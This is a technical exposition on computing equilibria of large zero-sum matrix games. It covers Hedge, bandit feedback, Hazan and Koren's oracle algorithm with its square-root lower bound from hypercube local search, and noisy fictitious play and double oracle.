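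Putting 2εN zeros in each column, instead of one, makes the two possible values differ by at least 2ε. Finding a 0 in a column then takes about 1/(2ε) look-ups. By the same reasoning as before, the algorithm has to find a 0 in at least a third of the columns, which takes about N/(6ε) look-ups. For a million strategies and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is about 1.7 million, while weighted random play reads billions of payoffs. In general, weighted random play reads more payoffs than the lower bound by a factor on the order of (log N)/ε.

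### Noisy payoffs

Weighted random play needs no change if the payoffs come from a simulator whose results vary from run to run. The regret proof applies to any losses between 0 and 1, including noisy ones. Sampling already replaces the expected payoffs Gq with one random column of the table, which equals Gq only on average. A noisy reading of that column still averages to Gq given the past, so the noise only adds another martingale term like the one from sampling.

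With noisy payoffs, however, the final check is no longer exact, because each total contains the noise of T readings and the ends of the bracket are estimates. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality and a union bound over all 2N totals limit the error. After 5,266 rounds with a million strategies, there is at least a 99% probability that no average is off by more than 0.043 in the direction that could make the bracket invalid. Moving the ceiling up and the floor down by 0.043 therefore gives a valid bracket, about 0.09 wider than before. The simulator must run again each time the method rereads a cell. If the simulator returned a stored result instead, the error would never average out, and the method would solve a slightly different game.

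### One payoff per round

In many settings a player can't read a whole row or column. Under bandit feedback, each round yields only one noisy payoff, for the pair of moves played. For example, a shop that tests one price against a competitor's price learns only what that pair of prices earned.

A player can still build an unbiased estimate of the whole payoff vector. If the player draws row i with probability p(i) and sees a loss of ℓ, the estimate is ℓ/p(i) for row i and 0 for every other row. A row with probability 0.01 and a loss of 0.5 gets an estimate of 50 in 1% of rounds and 0 in the rest, which averages to 0.5. These estimates can be far above 1, so the earlier regret bound no longer applies.

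Clarkson and colleagues prove a version of the regret bound that depends on the size of the squared estimates instead of their range. In each round, their method multiplies the weight of row i by 1 − ηx + η²x², where x is the row's estimated loss. The regret, measured on the estimates, is at most ln N/η plus η times the sum over rounds of the average squared estimate, weighted by the player's probabilities. For the bandit estimate above, row i contributes p(i)·(ℓ/p(i))² with probability p(i) and zero otherwise, so its expected contribution is ℓ². The N rows together contribute at most N per round in expectation.

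With the best η, each player's expected regret is at most 2√(NT·ln N), so their combined expected regret per round is at most ε after 16·N·ln N/ε² rounds. For a million strategies and ε = 0.1, this is 2.2 × 10¹⁰ rounds, and each round reads one payoff. Reading full rows and columns reduces the number of rounds by a factor on the order of N, but that version still reads 10.5 billion payoffs, about half as many.

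Ito, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Learning Two-Player Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback* that no method improves on a gap of order √(N/T) in the worst case, a result they credit to Klein and Young (1999). Any method therefore needs on the order of N/ε² noisy payoffs in the worst case to reach a gap of ε, and the simple method uses that number times a logarithm.

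All these guarantees are for the players' average strategies. Their final strategies can be much worse. According to *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (2026), if the players see only their own moves and payoffs and cannot communicate, the gap of their latest strategies can shrink no faster than t^(−1/4), compared with t^(−1/2) for the averages. At these rates, reducing the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 would take 10,000 times as many rounds for the latest strategies, but 100 times as many for the averages. To estimate only the value, a program can use the averages.

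### Games that are easier than the worst case

The worst-case bound comes from tables chosen for each T so that T noisy readings can barely detect the differences between strategies. In a fixed table, those differences stay the same as T grows, and several results from 2025 and 2026 use this fact.

Ito and colleagues let both players use Tsallis-INF, a bandit method that replaces the exponential weights with probabilities of the form 1/(η²(L + c)²), where L is a strategy's estimated total loss and c makes the probabilities add up to 1. These probabilities fall more slowly than exponential ones, so the method still tries poor strategies occasionally. If the game has a unique equilibrium consisting of one row and one column, each player's regret grows like log T multiplied by the sum of 1/Δ over all the other strategies, where Δ is how much a player loses by switching to that strategy while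 the opponent stays at the equilibrium. Ito and colleagues also prove that no algorithm with reasonable regret on all games can do better by more than a constant factor, even if it controls both players.

If every Δ is the same, this takes about N/(Δε) rounds, up to a logarithm, instead of N/ε². The saving appears only when ε is well below Δ. If the equilibrium mixes several strategies, the bound has another term in which the number of strategies in the mix replaces N. For example, with a million strategies, an equilibrium that mixes ten rows and ten columns, Δ = 0.1 for all the others and ε = 0.001, the formula gives about 2 × 10¹¹ rounds, ignoring constants, compared with 2 × 10¹² in the worst case. At ε = 0.01, the logarithm cancels nearly all of the saving.

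*An LP-Based Approach for Bilinear Saddle Point Problem with Instance-dependent Guarantee* (Jiang and Zhang, 2026) gives an algorithm whose sample count grows like 1/ε for every table, including tables with several equilibria. The algorithm first reads every entry several times and solves the linear program for the estimated table. It then drops strategies one by one as long as the optimum hardly changes, which identifies the strategies that an equilibrium uses. Finally, it solves the program repeatedly on the remaining strategies, adjusting the constraints as more samples arrive.

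The 1/ε count refers to the bias, the error that would remain after averaging the outputs of many independent runs. A single run can be further off, and Jiang and Zhang state that a high-probability guarantee requires repeating the algorithm. The count also includes a logarithm of N²/ε and a factor of N², since the algorithm samples the whole table. Ignoring constants that depend on the game, the count is lower than N log N/ε² only when ε is below about 1/(3N), which is 0.0003 for a thousand strategies.

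The broadest of these results covers one learner playing against an arbitrary opponent. Suppose the column player, who receives the payoffs, wants to earn nearly v per round from the start, without knowing the table. Playing the equilibrium of the estimated table is not good enough. In the two-by-two game, a column player whose estimates are slightly wrong might play column 1 with probability 1/3 + e. Against an opponent who always chooses row 2, that player earns 1/3 − e/2 per round, which is less than the value. If e shrinks like 1/√t, the total loss over T rounds is on the order of √T.

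Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, reduces the shortfall to a constant times log²T in every finite game, if the learner sees the opponent's moves as well as the noisy payoffs. The method treats entries with few readings as if they paid the maximum, so the learner keeps trying them until it has enough data. The learner also shifts its mix slightly after each of the opponent's moves. If the opponent keeps choosing row 2, the learner moves towards column 2, which pays 1/2 against that row, and the extra earnings make up for the estimation errors. Earlier guarantees with the same information covered every 2 × 2 game, but larger games only if the learner has a pure optimal strategy. If the learner can't see the opponent's moves, the shortfall must grow like √T in some 2 × 2 games. The constant in the log²T bound must depend on the table, because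 when the opponent has only one move, the game reduces to choosing among N noisy payoffs, where the worst-case loss is on the order of √(NT).

Since Zhang's guarantee holds against any opponent, both players can use the method at once. The expected average payoff then approaches the value at a rate of log²T/T. The average from a single run typically has a larger error, on the order of 1/√T, because the T payoffs are noisy. No method can avoid this sampling error. Even in a table with one cell, whose payoff is 1 with probability v and 0 otherwise, estimating v to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² readings.

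## How does a best-response oracle cut the running time to about √N?

Weighted random play needs few rounds, but each one takes a lot of computation. With an oracle, each round of fictitious play or double oracle takes little computation, but they can need N or more rounds. Hazan and Koren's algorithm combines the two approaches. It keeps weights, as Hedge does, but only on strategies that an oracle has returned and on a random sample of about √N others.

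Their theorem assumes that each payoff query and each call to a best-response oracle takes constant time. Up to logarithmic factors, the algorithm then finds an ε-equilibrium of any N-by-N game with high probability in time √N/ε², while weighted random play, which needs no oracle, takes time N/ε².

The main component is a method for playing one side of a repeated game with low regret. The description below is for the row player, and the column player's method is symmetric.

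### Why it is not enough to copy the leader

After each round, the row player's leader is the row with the smallest total loss so far. It is the best response to the column player's past frequencies, so one oracle call finds it, and fictitious play would choose it next. Regret compares the player's total loss with that of the row that leads at the end, so rows that never lead are irrelevant to it, however many there are.

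A player who always plays the current leader can do badly. Suppose only two rows ever lead, and the opponent always gives the current leader a loss of 1 and the other row a loss of 0. The two rows take turns in the lead, so each loses in about half of the rounds, while the player loses in all of them. The player's regret grows with the number of times the lead changes, even if the lead only moves between the same two rows.

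Suppose at most L distinct rows ever lead. If the player knew them in advance, it could simply run Hedge on those L rows. But they appear one at a time, and Hazan and Koren note that the worst-case regret over T rounds must then be on the order of √(LT), even for a player who reads every payoff. Getting the regret per round down to ε therefore takes about L/ε² rounds. If each round also took L steps to update L weights, the total would be L²/ε² steps, which is N/ε² when L is √N. So the method saves time only if each round takes very few steps.

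### Updating many weights with one payoff

To reduce the work per round, the player picks just one of the k strategies uniformly at random for each update, reads its loss, multiplies it by k, and treats the other losses as 0. Like the bandit estimate of the previous section, this estimate is unbiased but varies a lot, so the regret is on the order of √(kT) instead of √T, ignoring logarithms. Unlike a bandit player, this player makes separate random choices of which strategy to play and which loss to read.

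Ordinary Hedge is also slow to respond when a strategy improves after doing badly for a long time, because the strategy's weight has fallen close to zero and takes many rounds to recover. In every round, Hazan and Koren add 1/(kT) of the total weight to each strategy's weight. The regret bound then holds over any stretch of at most T rounds, and the player does not need to know when the stretch begins or ends.

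A program can add the same amount to all k weights without updating each one if it stores each weight as the sum of an individual part and a part that all the weights share. Each round then changes only one individual part and the shared part. If the program also keeps subtotals of the individual parts in a binary tree, it can draw a strategy with the right probability in about log k steps.

### When few leaders appear

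The Leaders method uses buffers of recent leaders. Each buffer has k slots that hold one strategy each, and the weights belong to the slots. When a strategy outside the buffer takes the lead, it replaces the one that led least recently and inherits that slot's weight. A strategy keeps its slot as long as fewer than k other strategies have led since it last did. During that time, the player's regret against it is on the order of √(kT).

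The right buffer size depends on how many leaders are active at the time, and the right learning rate also depends on how long they stay active. The player knows neither number, so Leaders runs one small instance for each pair of buffer size (2, 4, 8 and so on up to about L) and time span (2, 4, 8 and so on up to about T). A master Hedge, also with the small added share, chooses among the instances.

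For L = 1,000 and T = 3 × 10¹², there are 10 × 42 = 420 instances. Each one reads one payoff to update its weights and another to score the move it proposes, so the player reads about 840 payoffs per round. Reading a full column of a table with a million rows would take a million reads.

The proof that this works divides the rounds into epochs. An epoch ends when none of the strategies that have led up to and including its first round will lead again. If the leaders in eight rounds are A, B, A, C, B, D, D and E, the epochs are rounds 1–3, 4–5, 6–7 and 8, and they end with A, B, D and E in the lead, respectively.

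- Playing each epoch's final leader throughout that epoch would cost no more than playing the overall final leader in every round. Each of these strategies has the smallest total when its epoch ends, so replacing it with a later leader in all rounds up to that point cannot lower the total.
- Between the first and last lead of the strategy that ends an epoch, only strategies that drop out in that epoch or a neighbouring one can lead. A buffer large enough for those three groups therefore holds the strategy for the whole epoch, and some instance has a buffer of about that size.

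If epoch i lasts Tᵢ rounds and its three groups contain kᵢ strategies, the regret in that epoch is on the order of √(kᵢTᵢ). Each strategy drops out only once, so the kᵢ add up to at most 3L. Since the Tᵢ add up to T, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of the √(kᵢTᵢ) by √(3LT). Including the regret added by the master, the total is at most 25√(LT·ln(2LT)).

### When many leaders appear

In the bigger-number game, where double oracle climbs from 1 to N one number at a time, nearly every strategy can become a leader. Using only the leaders would then give regret on the order of √(NT), so the method would still need about N/ε² rounds.

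Hazan and Koren handle this case by having the row player draw 2√N·ln T rows uniformly at random before play starts. For a million rows and T = 3 × 10¹², this is about 58,000 rows. If all the rows are ranked by the last round in which each one leads, with the final leader first, the sample almost certainly contains one of the top √N rows. We call this row x and the last round in which it leads T₀.

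- Up to round T₀, a version of Hedge on the sampled rows, reading one payoff per update, has low regret against x. Since x leads in round T₀, it is the best of all N rows up to then.
- After round T₀, only rows ranked above x can lead, and there are fewer than √N of them. Leaders with L = √N therefore has low regret from there on.

The bound for Leaders compares the player's loss after T₀ with the increase in the best row's total over the same rounds. Adding the two bounds gives the regret against the final leader over the whole game. The player can't identify x or T₀ during play but doesn't need to, because a second master Hedge chooses between the two methods and its guarantee holds separately before and after T₀.

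In the bigger-number game, the sample almost certainly contains one of the top 1,000 numbers out of a million, so at most 1,000 steps of the climb remain. Hazan and Koren compare this to a classical randomised algorithm for local search, which Aldous pointed out in 1983. It guesses many points, takes the best one, and improves it step by step.

The √N comes from choosing the sample size S to balance the regret before and after T₀. A sample of S rows leaves about N/S later leaders to follow. The regret is then on the order of √(ST) before T₀ and √(NT/S) after it. These are equal at S = √N, which makes the total regret on the order of N^(1/4)·√T. Dividing by T and setting the result equal to ε gives T = √N/ε².

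### Two players who react to each other

This analysis assumes that the opponent chooses all moves in advance. In a game, the column player reacts to the row player's moves, so the losses in later rounds depend on the row player's earlier random choices. Hazan and Koren therefore have the row player draw one move to play in each round and make fresh, independent draws to update its weights, so the move the opponent sees never enters those weights directly. They then use a standard result to extend the regret bound to opponents who react, and to make it hold with high probability instead of only on average.

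The algorithm for games lets both players use this method.

1. Each player draws a move from their current probabilities, and both play.
2. Each player asks the oracle for a best response to the opponent's frequencies so far. The oracle's input is a list that changes by one move per round, so a program does not have to rewrite it.
3. Each player updates the weights, using the new leader and a few payoffs against the opponent's latest move.

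After T rounds, the algorithm outputs the frequencies with which each player chose each move. As with weighted random play, the duality gap equals the sum of the two players' regrets per round. With probability at least 1 − δ, this gap is at most 80·N^(1/4)·ln(NT/δ)/√T.

The step from fixed to reacting opponents has a weak point. The standard result requires that the player's past moves reveal nothing about the next move beyond what the past losses reveal. Fresh draws for the updates do not meet this requirement, because the player samples the rows only once and keeps playing from that sample.

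An opponent who could set any losses could exploit this. The opponent sets every loss to 0 until the player has revealed every sampled row. From then on, the opponent sets the loss to 1 for the sampled rows, the rows that start in the buffers and all past leaders, and to 0 for every other row. The player then loses 1 per round for nearly N rounds, although some rows have never lost anything. The player could prevent this by drawing a new sample and replaying the whole history before every move, but that takes on the order of T² steps, or about N/ε⁴, which cancels the speed-up.

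This example does not refute the theorem for matrix games, where the opponent has only N columns to choose from and follows the same algorithm instead of trying to find the sample. But the published proof allows each player's opponent to react arbitrarily, so it needs an additional argument that uses these restrictions.

Hazan and Koren also remark that only one player needs to use their method and the other could use plain fictitious play. They do not prove this, and it does not follow from one player's low regret. For example, the payoff matrix with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.3, 0.3) has value 0.3. Fictitious play is predictable, so a row player who anticipates the column player can always choose whichever of the first two rows has zero loss, which makes the row player's regret far less than zero. But the row player's frequencies then involve only the first two rows, so the upper bound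 on the value is at least 0.5. The lower bound is at most 0.3, so the duality gap never falls below 0.2. Hazan and Koren's algorithm doesn't anticipate moves, and the remark may well be true for it.

### What the constants amount to

The theorem gives an explicit number of rounds,

T = (240²·√N/ε²)·ln²(240N/(εδ)),

where δ is the failure probability. For a million strategies and ε = δ = 0.1, this is 57,600 × 1,000 × 100 × 571, or about 3.3 × 10¹² rounds. The table has only 10¹² entries, so reading all of them and solving the linear program would take fewer payoff reads. Weighted random play gives the same guarantee after about 6 billion reads, without an oracle.

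The table compares the theorem's T with N ln N/ε², the order of the running time of weighted random play. All figures are for ε = δ = 0.1. The third column comes from adding up the separate bounds in Hazan and Koren's proof without rounding them up.

| N | Rounds in the theorem | Rounds without rounding up | N ln N/ε² | Entries in the table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 3.3 × 10¹² | 3.9 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 × 10⁹ | 10¹² |
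| 10⁹ | 1.7 × 10¹⁴ | 1.6 × 10¹² | 2.1 × 10¹² | 10¹⁸ |
| 10¹³ | 2.9 × 10¹⁶ | 2.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.0 × 10¹⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 10¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | 8.2 × 10¹⁵ | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 10³² |

With the theorem's constants, the new method needs fewer than N ln N/ε² rounds only when N is at least about 10¹³. This threshold depends on ε only through the logarithm.

Much of the constant comes from loose bounds in the proof. One player's regret is a sum of several terms, and only some of them contain a full logarithm. The paper replaces the whole sum with 40·N^(1/4)·√T·ln(NT), then rounds up again when calculating T. Keeping the terms separate reduces the number of rounds for a million strategies by a factor of about 85 and moves the crossing point from 10¹³ to about 600 million strategies.

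Comparing rounds with steps makes the method look faster than it is, because each round takes many steps. With 840 reads per player per round, the theorem's 3.3 × 10¹² rounds for a million strategies require about 5.5 × 10¹⁵ payoff reads. Measured in payoff reads, the method's guarantee becomes better than that of weighted random play only above about N = 10²⁰ with the theorem's constants, or about 10¹⁵ without the rounding. The number game with 50 binary digits is that large, with 10¹⁵ pure strategies per player. But at N = 10¹⁵ the smaller count is still over 10¹⁵ rounds, so at ε = 0.1 there is no size at which the method is both feasible to run and guaranteed to do better than weighted random play.

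These numbers are upper bounds that cover every game, and the algorithm may converge much sooner on a particular one. A program can stop early by checking the bracket. Because the learning rates depend on T, the program would start with a small T, then double it and restart whenever the bracket is too wide. The theorem's T would then only limit how long the doubling can continue.

The theorem's main contribution is to show that ordinary best-response oracles allow a running time that grows like √N in every game, provided that the argument about reacting opponents can be completed. It does not give a practical method for games with a million strategies.

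### Simpler methods that came later

Dziwoki and Horčík call the algorithm "quite a complicated" one, and the code they released runs their much simpler noisy version of fictitious play. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) also reports experiments with noisy oracles, where the noise clearly helped. These methods need an oracle that can add the noise, which is a stronger oracle than the one in Hazan and Koren's theorem.

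The method of Dinh and colleagues is closer to Leaders. It also keeps weights only on best responses found so far, and it adds only strategies that are best responses to the average loss since the last reset. But it has no random sample to shorten the climb in the bigger-number game.

Leaders needs no sample if the game itself limits the number of leaders. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) studies games in which an unknown set of r strategies does better than all the others, whatever the opponent plays. An example is a debate in which only a tiny share of possible strings of words are sensible arguments. The paper's first algorithm starts with one strategy and adds best responses to past play. Every strategy it adds provably belongs to the hidden set, so its regret depends on r and not on N.

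The same reasoning applies to Leaders. A strategy outside the hidden set has a worse total than every strategy inside it, so it never leads, and L is at most r. The regret is then on the order of √(rT), up to logarithms, so about r/ε² rounds are enough. For r = 100 and ε = 0.1, this is 10,000 rounds before constants and logarithms, whether the full game has a million strategies or 10¹⁵.

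## Why can no method with ordinary best-response oracles beat √N, and what gets around the bound?

Hazan and Koren's algorithm runs in time on the order of √N/ε², ignoring logarithms. In the same paper, they prove that the factor √N is unavoidable. For every randomised algorithm that uses payoff queries and best-response oracles, there is an N-by-N game whose value it cannot estimate to within 1/4 with probability above 2/3 in fewer than about √N/log³N steps. The proof turns the older problem of finding a function's highest point into a game in which each oracle call reveals little more than the next step uphill.

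### Finding the highest corner of a cube

A d-dimensional hypercube has 2^d corners, one for each string of d bits. Two corners are neighbours if their strings differ in exactly one bit. Suppose a function f gives every corner a whole number, and only one corner has a value at least as large as those of all its neighbours. That corner is the maximum of f. Every other corner has a neighbour with a larger value, so an algorithm that keeps moving to the neighbour with the largest value always reaches the maximum, though it can take very many steps.

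The problem, which Hazan and Koren adapt from a 1983 paper by David Aldous, is to decide whether the maximum of f is even or odd while looking up as few values of f as possible. Raising the maximum by one changes the answer but leaves every other value of f the same, so an algorithm that has not looked up the corner where f is largest can only guess.

Each hard function contains a long hidden path. In *Lower Bounds for Local Search by Quantum Arguments*, Aaronson constructs the path with a random walk from a known corner h. (His functions have a hidden minimum, which is changed to a maximum here.) The walk cycles through the d bits in order, flips each with probability 1/2, and stops after 2^(d/2)/100 steps. The function rises along the walk, so the last corner is the maximum. Corners off the path have lower values than every corner on it, and their values fall with distance from h, so looking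 them up reveals only the way back to h.

An algorithm can follow the path from h, which takes up to 2^(d/2)/100 steps. It can also try corners at random, but the path covers so few corners that finding one on it takes at least about 100·2^(d/2) tries on average. Knowing part of the path does not allow a shortcut, because after d more steps a fresh coin toss has set every bit, and the walk's position is uniformly random wherever it was before. For d = 40, the path has about 10,500 steps and the cube has 1.1 trillion corners.

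To prove the bound, Aaronson compares each path with others that agree with it up to a random step and then continue with new coin tosses. The new part visits any particular corner with probability at most on the order of d²/2^(d/2). One look-up therefore distinguishes only about that share of the pairs of paths, so the algorithm needs on the order of 2^(d/2)/d² look-ups. Aldous had proved a slightly weaker bound by analysing a random walk directly.

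The best algorithm comes close to this bound. *Spectral Lower Bounds for Local Search* (2024) reports that Aldous also analysed an algorithm that samples random corners and climbs from the highest one, which takes on the order of √d·2^(d/2) look-ups. *(Almost) tight bounds for randomized and quantum Local Search*, by Shengyu Zhang, proves that no randomised algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The path in Zhang's proof uses about half of the bits for random moves and the rest to count the steps, so it never visits a corner twice.

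### Turning the function into a game

In Hazan and Koren's game, N = 2^d and both players choose a corner. The column player receives 1 if f is higher at its corner than at the row player's, and 0 otherwise, except that when both choose the corner where f is largest, it receives 1/4 if the maximum of f is even and 3/4 if it is odd. The game resembles the bigger-number game, but the order of the strategies is hidden.

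If the row player chooses the top, it loses 0 against every other column, so the column player's best choice is also the top. If the column player chooses the top, it earns 1 against every other row, so the row player's best choice is the top as well. The top cell is therefore an equilibrium, and its entry is the value of the game. Any estimate with an error below 1/4 is enough to determine whether the maximum is even or odd.

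The game also needs best-response oracles. Given a mixed strategy, the oracle looks up f at the corners that the strategy uses and at their neighbours, and returns the highest corner it finds. This is always a valid best reply:

- If the mix does not use the top, its highest corner has a higher neighbour. The oracle's reply therefore beats every corner in the mix, which gives the replying player the best possible payoff.
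- If the mix uses the top, the oracle returns the top. For the column player, the top earns 1 against every other row and 1/4 or 3/4 against the top row, where every other column earns 0. For the row player, the top loses 0 against every other column and 1/4 or 3/4 against the top column, where every other row loses 1.

The table shows a cube with three dimensions, so each player has eight strategies.

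| Corner | f | Neighbours, with f | Oracle's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 4 | 001 (5), 010 (3), 100 (3) | 001 |
| 001 | 5 | 000 (4), 011 (6), 101 (2) | 011 |
| 010 | 3 | 000 (4), 011 (6), 110 (8) | 110 |
| 011 | 6 | 001 (5), 010 (3), 111 (7) | 111 |
| 100 | 3 | 000 (4), 101 (2), 110 (8) | 110 |
| 101 | 2 | 001 (5), 100 (3), 111 (7) | 111 |
| 110 | 8 | 010 (3), 100 (3), 111 (7) | 110 |
| 111 | 7 | 011 (6), 101 (2), 110 (8) | 110 |

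The hidden path runs from 000 through 001, 011 and 111 to 110, where f reaches its maximum of 8. Because 8 is even, the value of the game is 1/4. If f were 9 at 110, the value would be 3/4, and only one of the table's 64 cells would change.

Suppose an algorithm starts by asking for a best reply for the column player to row 000. Columns 001, 011, 111 and 110 all earn 1 against it, so all four are best replies, but the oracle returns 001. If the algorithm keeps asking for a best reply to the latest answer, it gets 011, 111, 110 and then 110 again. It has reached the top after five calls, and a payoff query on the top cell returns 1/4.

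Mixing corners does not help much. If the row player mixes 000 and 101 equally, the oracle looks up those two corners and their neighbours and returns 111, the highest of them. Column 110 would earn just as much, but it does not neighbour either row.

### From look-ups to running time

A program can solve Aldous's problem by running any algorithm that estimates the value of these games and looking up f to answer its queries. Each strategy that the algorithm names in a query takes at most d + 1 look-ups, one for the corner and one for each neighbour. Since the program needs on the order of 2^(d/2)/d² look-ups, the algorithm has to name on the order of 2^(d/2)/d³ different strategies, which is √N/log³N. Writing down each name takes at least one step, so this is also a lower bound on the running time.

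The logarithms matter at moderate sizes. With logarithms to base 2 and a constant of 1, √N/log³N is only 0.13 for N = 2²⁰, about a million, and it does not exceed 1 until N is about 2³⁰. Shengyu Zhang's sharper bound on look-ups improves the result to √N/√(log N), or about 230 for N = 2²⁰. (That bound is for finding the top, but an algorithm cannot determine the parity without looking up the top, so the two problems differ by only a constant factor.)

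These games need only slightly more steps than that. An algorithm can draw 1,024 corners at random, ask for the best reply to their uniform mix, and then keep asking for the best reply to the latest reply. On average, about 1,000 corners are higher than the best one in the sample, and each reply is higher than the one before, so about 2√N steps are enough.

The proof still works if the top cell contains 0 or 1 instead of 1/4 or 3/4, and the value of the game is then 0 or 1. The √N bound therefore holds for every error below 1/2.

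Deterministic algorithms need many more steps than randomised ones. Aaronson describes an argument by Llewellyn, Tovey and Trick in which an adversary answers every look-up with a value better than all the earlier ones, until the corners looked up cut the cube into separate pieces. Cutting it into large pieces takes on the order of 2^d/√d look-ups. The adversary can still fill in the rest of f so that it has a single local maximum, so a deterministic algorithm needs on the order of N/(log N)^1.5 steps in the game. For N = 2²⁰ that is about 12,000 steps, compared with 230 for a randomised algorithm, again ignoring constants.

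### What the bound implies

Finding good strategies, like estimating the value, takes at least about √N steps in this model, because an algorithm that has an approximate equilibrium can estimate the value with two oracle calls and a few thousand payoff queries. Hazan and Koren's algorithm finds good strategies in about √N/ε² steps, if its proof can be completed for opponents who react. The two problems are linked in the hidden game because, if its value is 1/4, a row player who wants to lose at most 0.35 on average has to choose the top corner with probability at least 0.87.

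Lipton and Young proved that small mixes exist in every game, but these mixes can be just as hard to find. The hidden game needs only one row, whose index takes 20 bits when there are a million strategies. Given the index, anyone can verify the row with two oracle calls, which both return the same corner, and one payoff query. Finding the index without help takes on the order of √N steps.

The bound applies to the number of strategies an algorithm names, not to rounds or oracle calls. A single call with a mix of all N corners returns the top, but writing down that mix takes N steps. Weighted random play needs only on the order of log N/ε² rounds, but it updates every strategy in each one. Dziwoki and Horčík describe the bound as a limit on the number of iterations, which is correct for methods such as fictitious play and double oracle because they name only a few new strategies per round.

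Proving a limit on oracle calls needs a different argument. In *Regret-Oracle Complexity Tradeoffs in Agnostic Online Learning*, Attias, Hanneke and Ramaswami (2026) prove one for a learner who predicts yes-or-no labels. The learner can ask an oracle which rule in an unknown collection best fits a list of labelled examples. If the learner makes Q calls over T rounds, with Q far below √T, its regret (how many more mistakes it makes than the best rule) is at least on the order of T/Q, even for some very simple collections of rules. With 100 calls in a million rounds, the regret is at least on the order of 10,000 mistakes.

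Hazan and Koren use their bound to derive a limit on learning. Two low-regret learners playing each other would find the value of the game, so no learner with both oracles can guarantee an expected regret below 1/16 per round, over at least 20 rounds, in fewer than about √N/log³N steps. The difficulty comes from opponents whose play can change over time. If the opponent's moves were independent draws from a fixed mixed strategy, the learner could find a nearly optimal reply from about log N observed moves and one oracle call.

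The same limit applies to learners who choose a point in a d-dimensional cube, even if the losses change slowly from point to point. Hazan and Koren put the N strategies at the corners and interpolate the losses between them. The learner's running time must then grow exponentially with d, even with an oracle that minimises the losses exactly.

### Unhelpful ties are not essential

In the published proof, the oracle always picks a nearby reply from many equally good ones. An oracle that broke ties uniformly at random would make the game easy. Each reply would be a random corner higher than the last, so the number of higher corners remaining would fall by about half each time. Even starting from the lowest of a million corners, an algorithm would need only about 14 calls on average to reach the highest.

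A small change to the payoffs removes these ties. The column player now earns 1 for beating a neighbouring corner but only 7/8 for beating any other. The row player loses 0 when the column player's corner is the same or a neighbour, and 1/8 when it is any other corner that is not higher. The top cell stays the same and is still an equilibrium because 1/4 and 3/4 both lie between 1/8 and 7/8.

If the row player's mixed strategy does not use the top, the highest corner in the mix's neighbourhood beats every row in the mix and is next to at least one of them, so it earns more than 7/8 on average. A column outside the neighbourhood is not next to any of these rows, so it earns at most 7/8. Every best reply is therefore in the neighbourhood, however the oracle breaks ties. The same is true for the row player's replies and for mixes that use the top, so the argument from look-ups to running time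 works as before. In the bigger-number game, Zhang and Sandholm get the same effect by doubling the payoff for winning by exactly one.

Random tie-breaking is therefore not enough to beat √N in every game. To beat it, either the oracle must return some strategies that are not best replies, or the game must have a structure that rules out such hidden paths.

### An oracle with random noise

Dziwoki and Horčík study an oracle that adds a fresh random number to each pure strategy's total payoff before picking the best strategy. Each number follows a Gumbel distribution, so the probability that it is at most x is exp(−e^(−x/β)), where the scale β controls how large the noise is.

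With this distribution, the oracle returns strategy i with probability wᵢ/W, as Hedge does. Here Kᵢ is the total payoff of strategy i, wᵢ = exp(Kᵢ/β) is its weight, and W is the sum of all the weights.

1. The noisy total of strategy i is at most m with probability exp(−wᵢ·e^(−m/β)).
2. The noise is independent, so all N noisy totals are at most m with probability exp(−W·e^(−m/β)).
3. The probability density of strategy i having the highest noisy total, at level m, is the density of its own total at m times the probability that all the others are lower. This equals (wᵢ/β)·e^(−m/β)·exp(−W·e^(−m/β)).
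4. That expression is wᵢ/W times the density of the maximum. Adding up over all m gives a probability of wᵢ/W.

Fictitious play with such an oracle is the same as weighted random play with learning rate η = 1/β, so it needs only on the order of log N/ε² expected rounds to reach a gap of ε. Fudenberg and Kreps introduced this kind of noisy play in 1993 as stochastic fictitious play, and Hofbauer and Sandholm proved in 2002 that it converges.

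For a million strategies and ε = 0.1, weighted random play takes 5,266 rounds, and Dziwoki and Horčík's formula gives β ≈ 6.9. The noise then has a standard deviation of about 9, while a strategy's total changes by at most 1 per round, so the players choose almost uniformly at first. Dziwoki and Horčík's algorithm also calls the exact oracles every round to compute the bracket, so the noise never makes the final answer wrong.

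Noise also protects fictitious play against an opponent who anticipates its moves. If the noise is redrawn every round, the opponent can predict only the probabilities of the moves, and the Hedge bound applies. In a two-by-two game with payoffs between 0 and 1 and a suitable β, the expected regret over 10,000 rounds is then at most 59, or about 0.006 per round.

The lower bound does not apply because neighbouring corners no longer determine the oracle's reply. Noise can make the oracle return any of the N corners, however far it is from the corners in the mixed strategy, so a program that simulates the oracle would have to look up f at almost every corner.

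In an unstructured table, generating the noise takes as much work as it saves. The oracle needs a fresh random number for each of the N strategies, so one call takes at least N steps. With two noisy calls per round, 5,266 rounds use about 10.5 billion random numbers, the same as the number of payoffs that weighted random play reads. The running time therefore grows at least linearly with N, even though the number of rounds is logarithmic in N.

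### Noise in double oracle

Like ordinary double oracle, stochastic double oracle solves the small game made of the strategies found so far, but it adds noisy best responses. Dziwoki and Horčík prove that it needs on the order of log N expected rounds on two versions of the bigger-number game where ordinary double oracle can need N.

In the first version, every win has the same payoff. The method uses uniform noise too small to turn a losing number into a winning one, so the noise only randomizes the choice among winning numbers. Each reply then removes about half of the remaining higher numbers on average, and the expected number of rounds is at most 1 + 4 ln N, or about 56 for a million numbers.

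In the second version, winning by exactly one pays double, so the only best reply is the next number up. Larger noise makes the oracle return that number in slightly more than half of the calls and a random higher number, which may be much closer to N, in the rest. The distance to N falls by at least a quarter on average, which again gives a logarithmic number of rounds. Dziwoki and Horčík have no such bound for general games.

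The experiments use ε = 0.1 and start from the worst strategies. The table shows how noise changed the number of rounds. In Morra, players show some fingers and guess the total. In Colonel Blotto, they divide units among battlefields.

| Game | Fictitious play | Double oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Bigger number, both versions | Far fewer rounds in large games | Far fewer rounds |
| Morra | Far fewer rounds with many fingers | Fewer rounds |
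| Colonel Blotto, five battlefields | Not tested | Fewer rounds |
| Random payoffs | No gain | No gain, and slower with large noise |
| Shortest path on a grid | Not tested | Fewer rounds, especially on larger grids |

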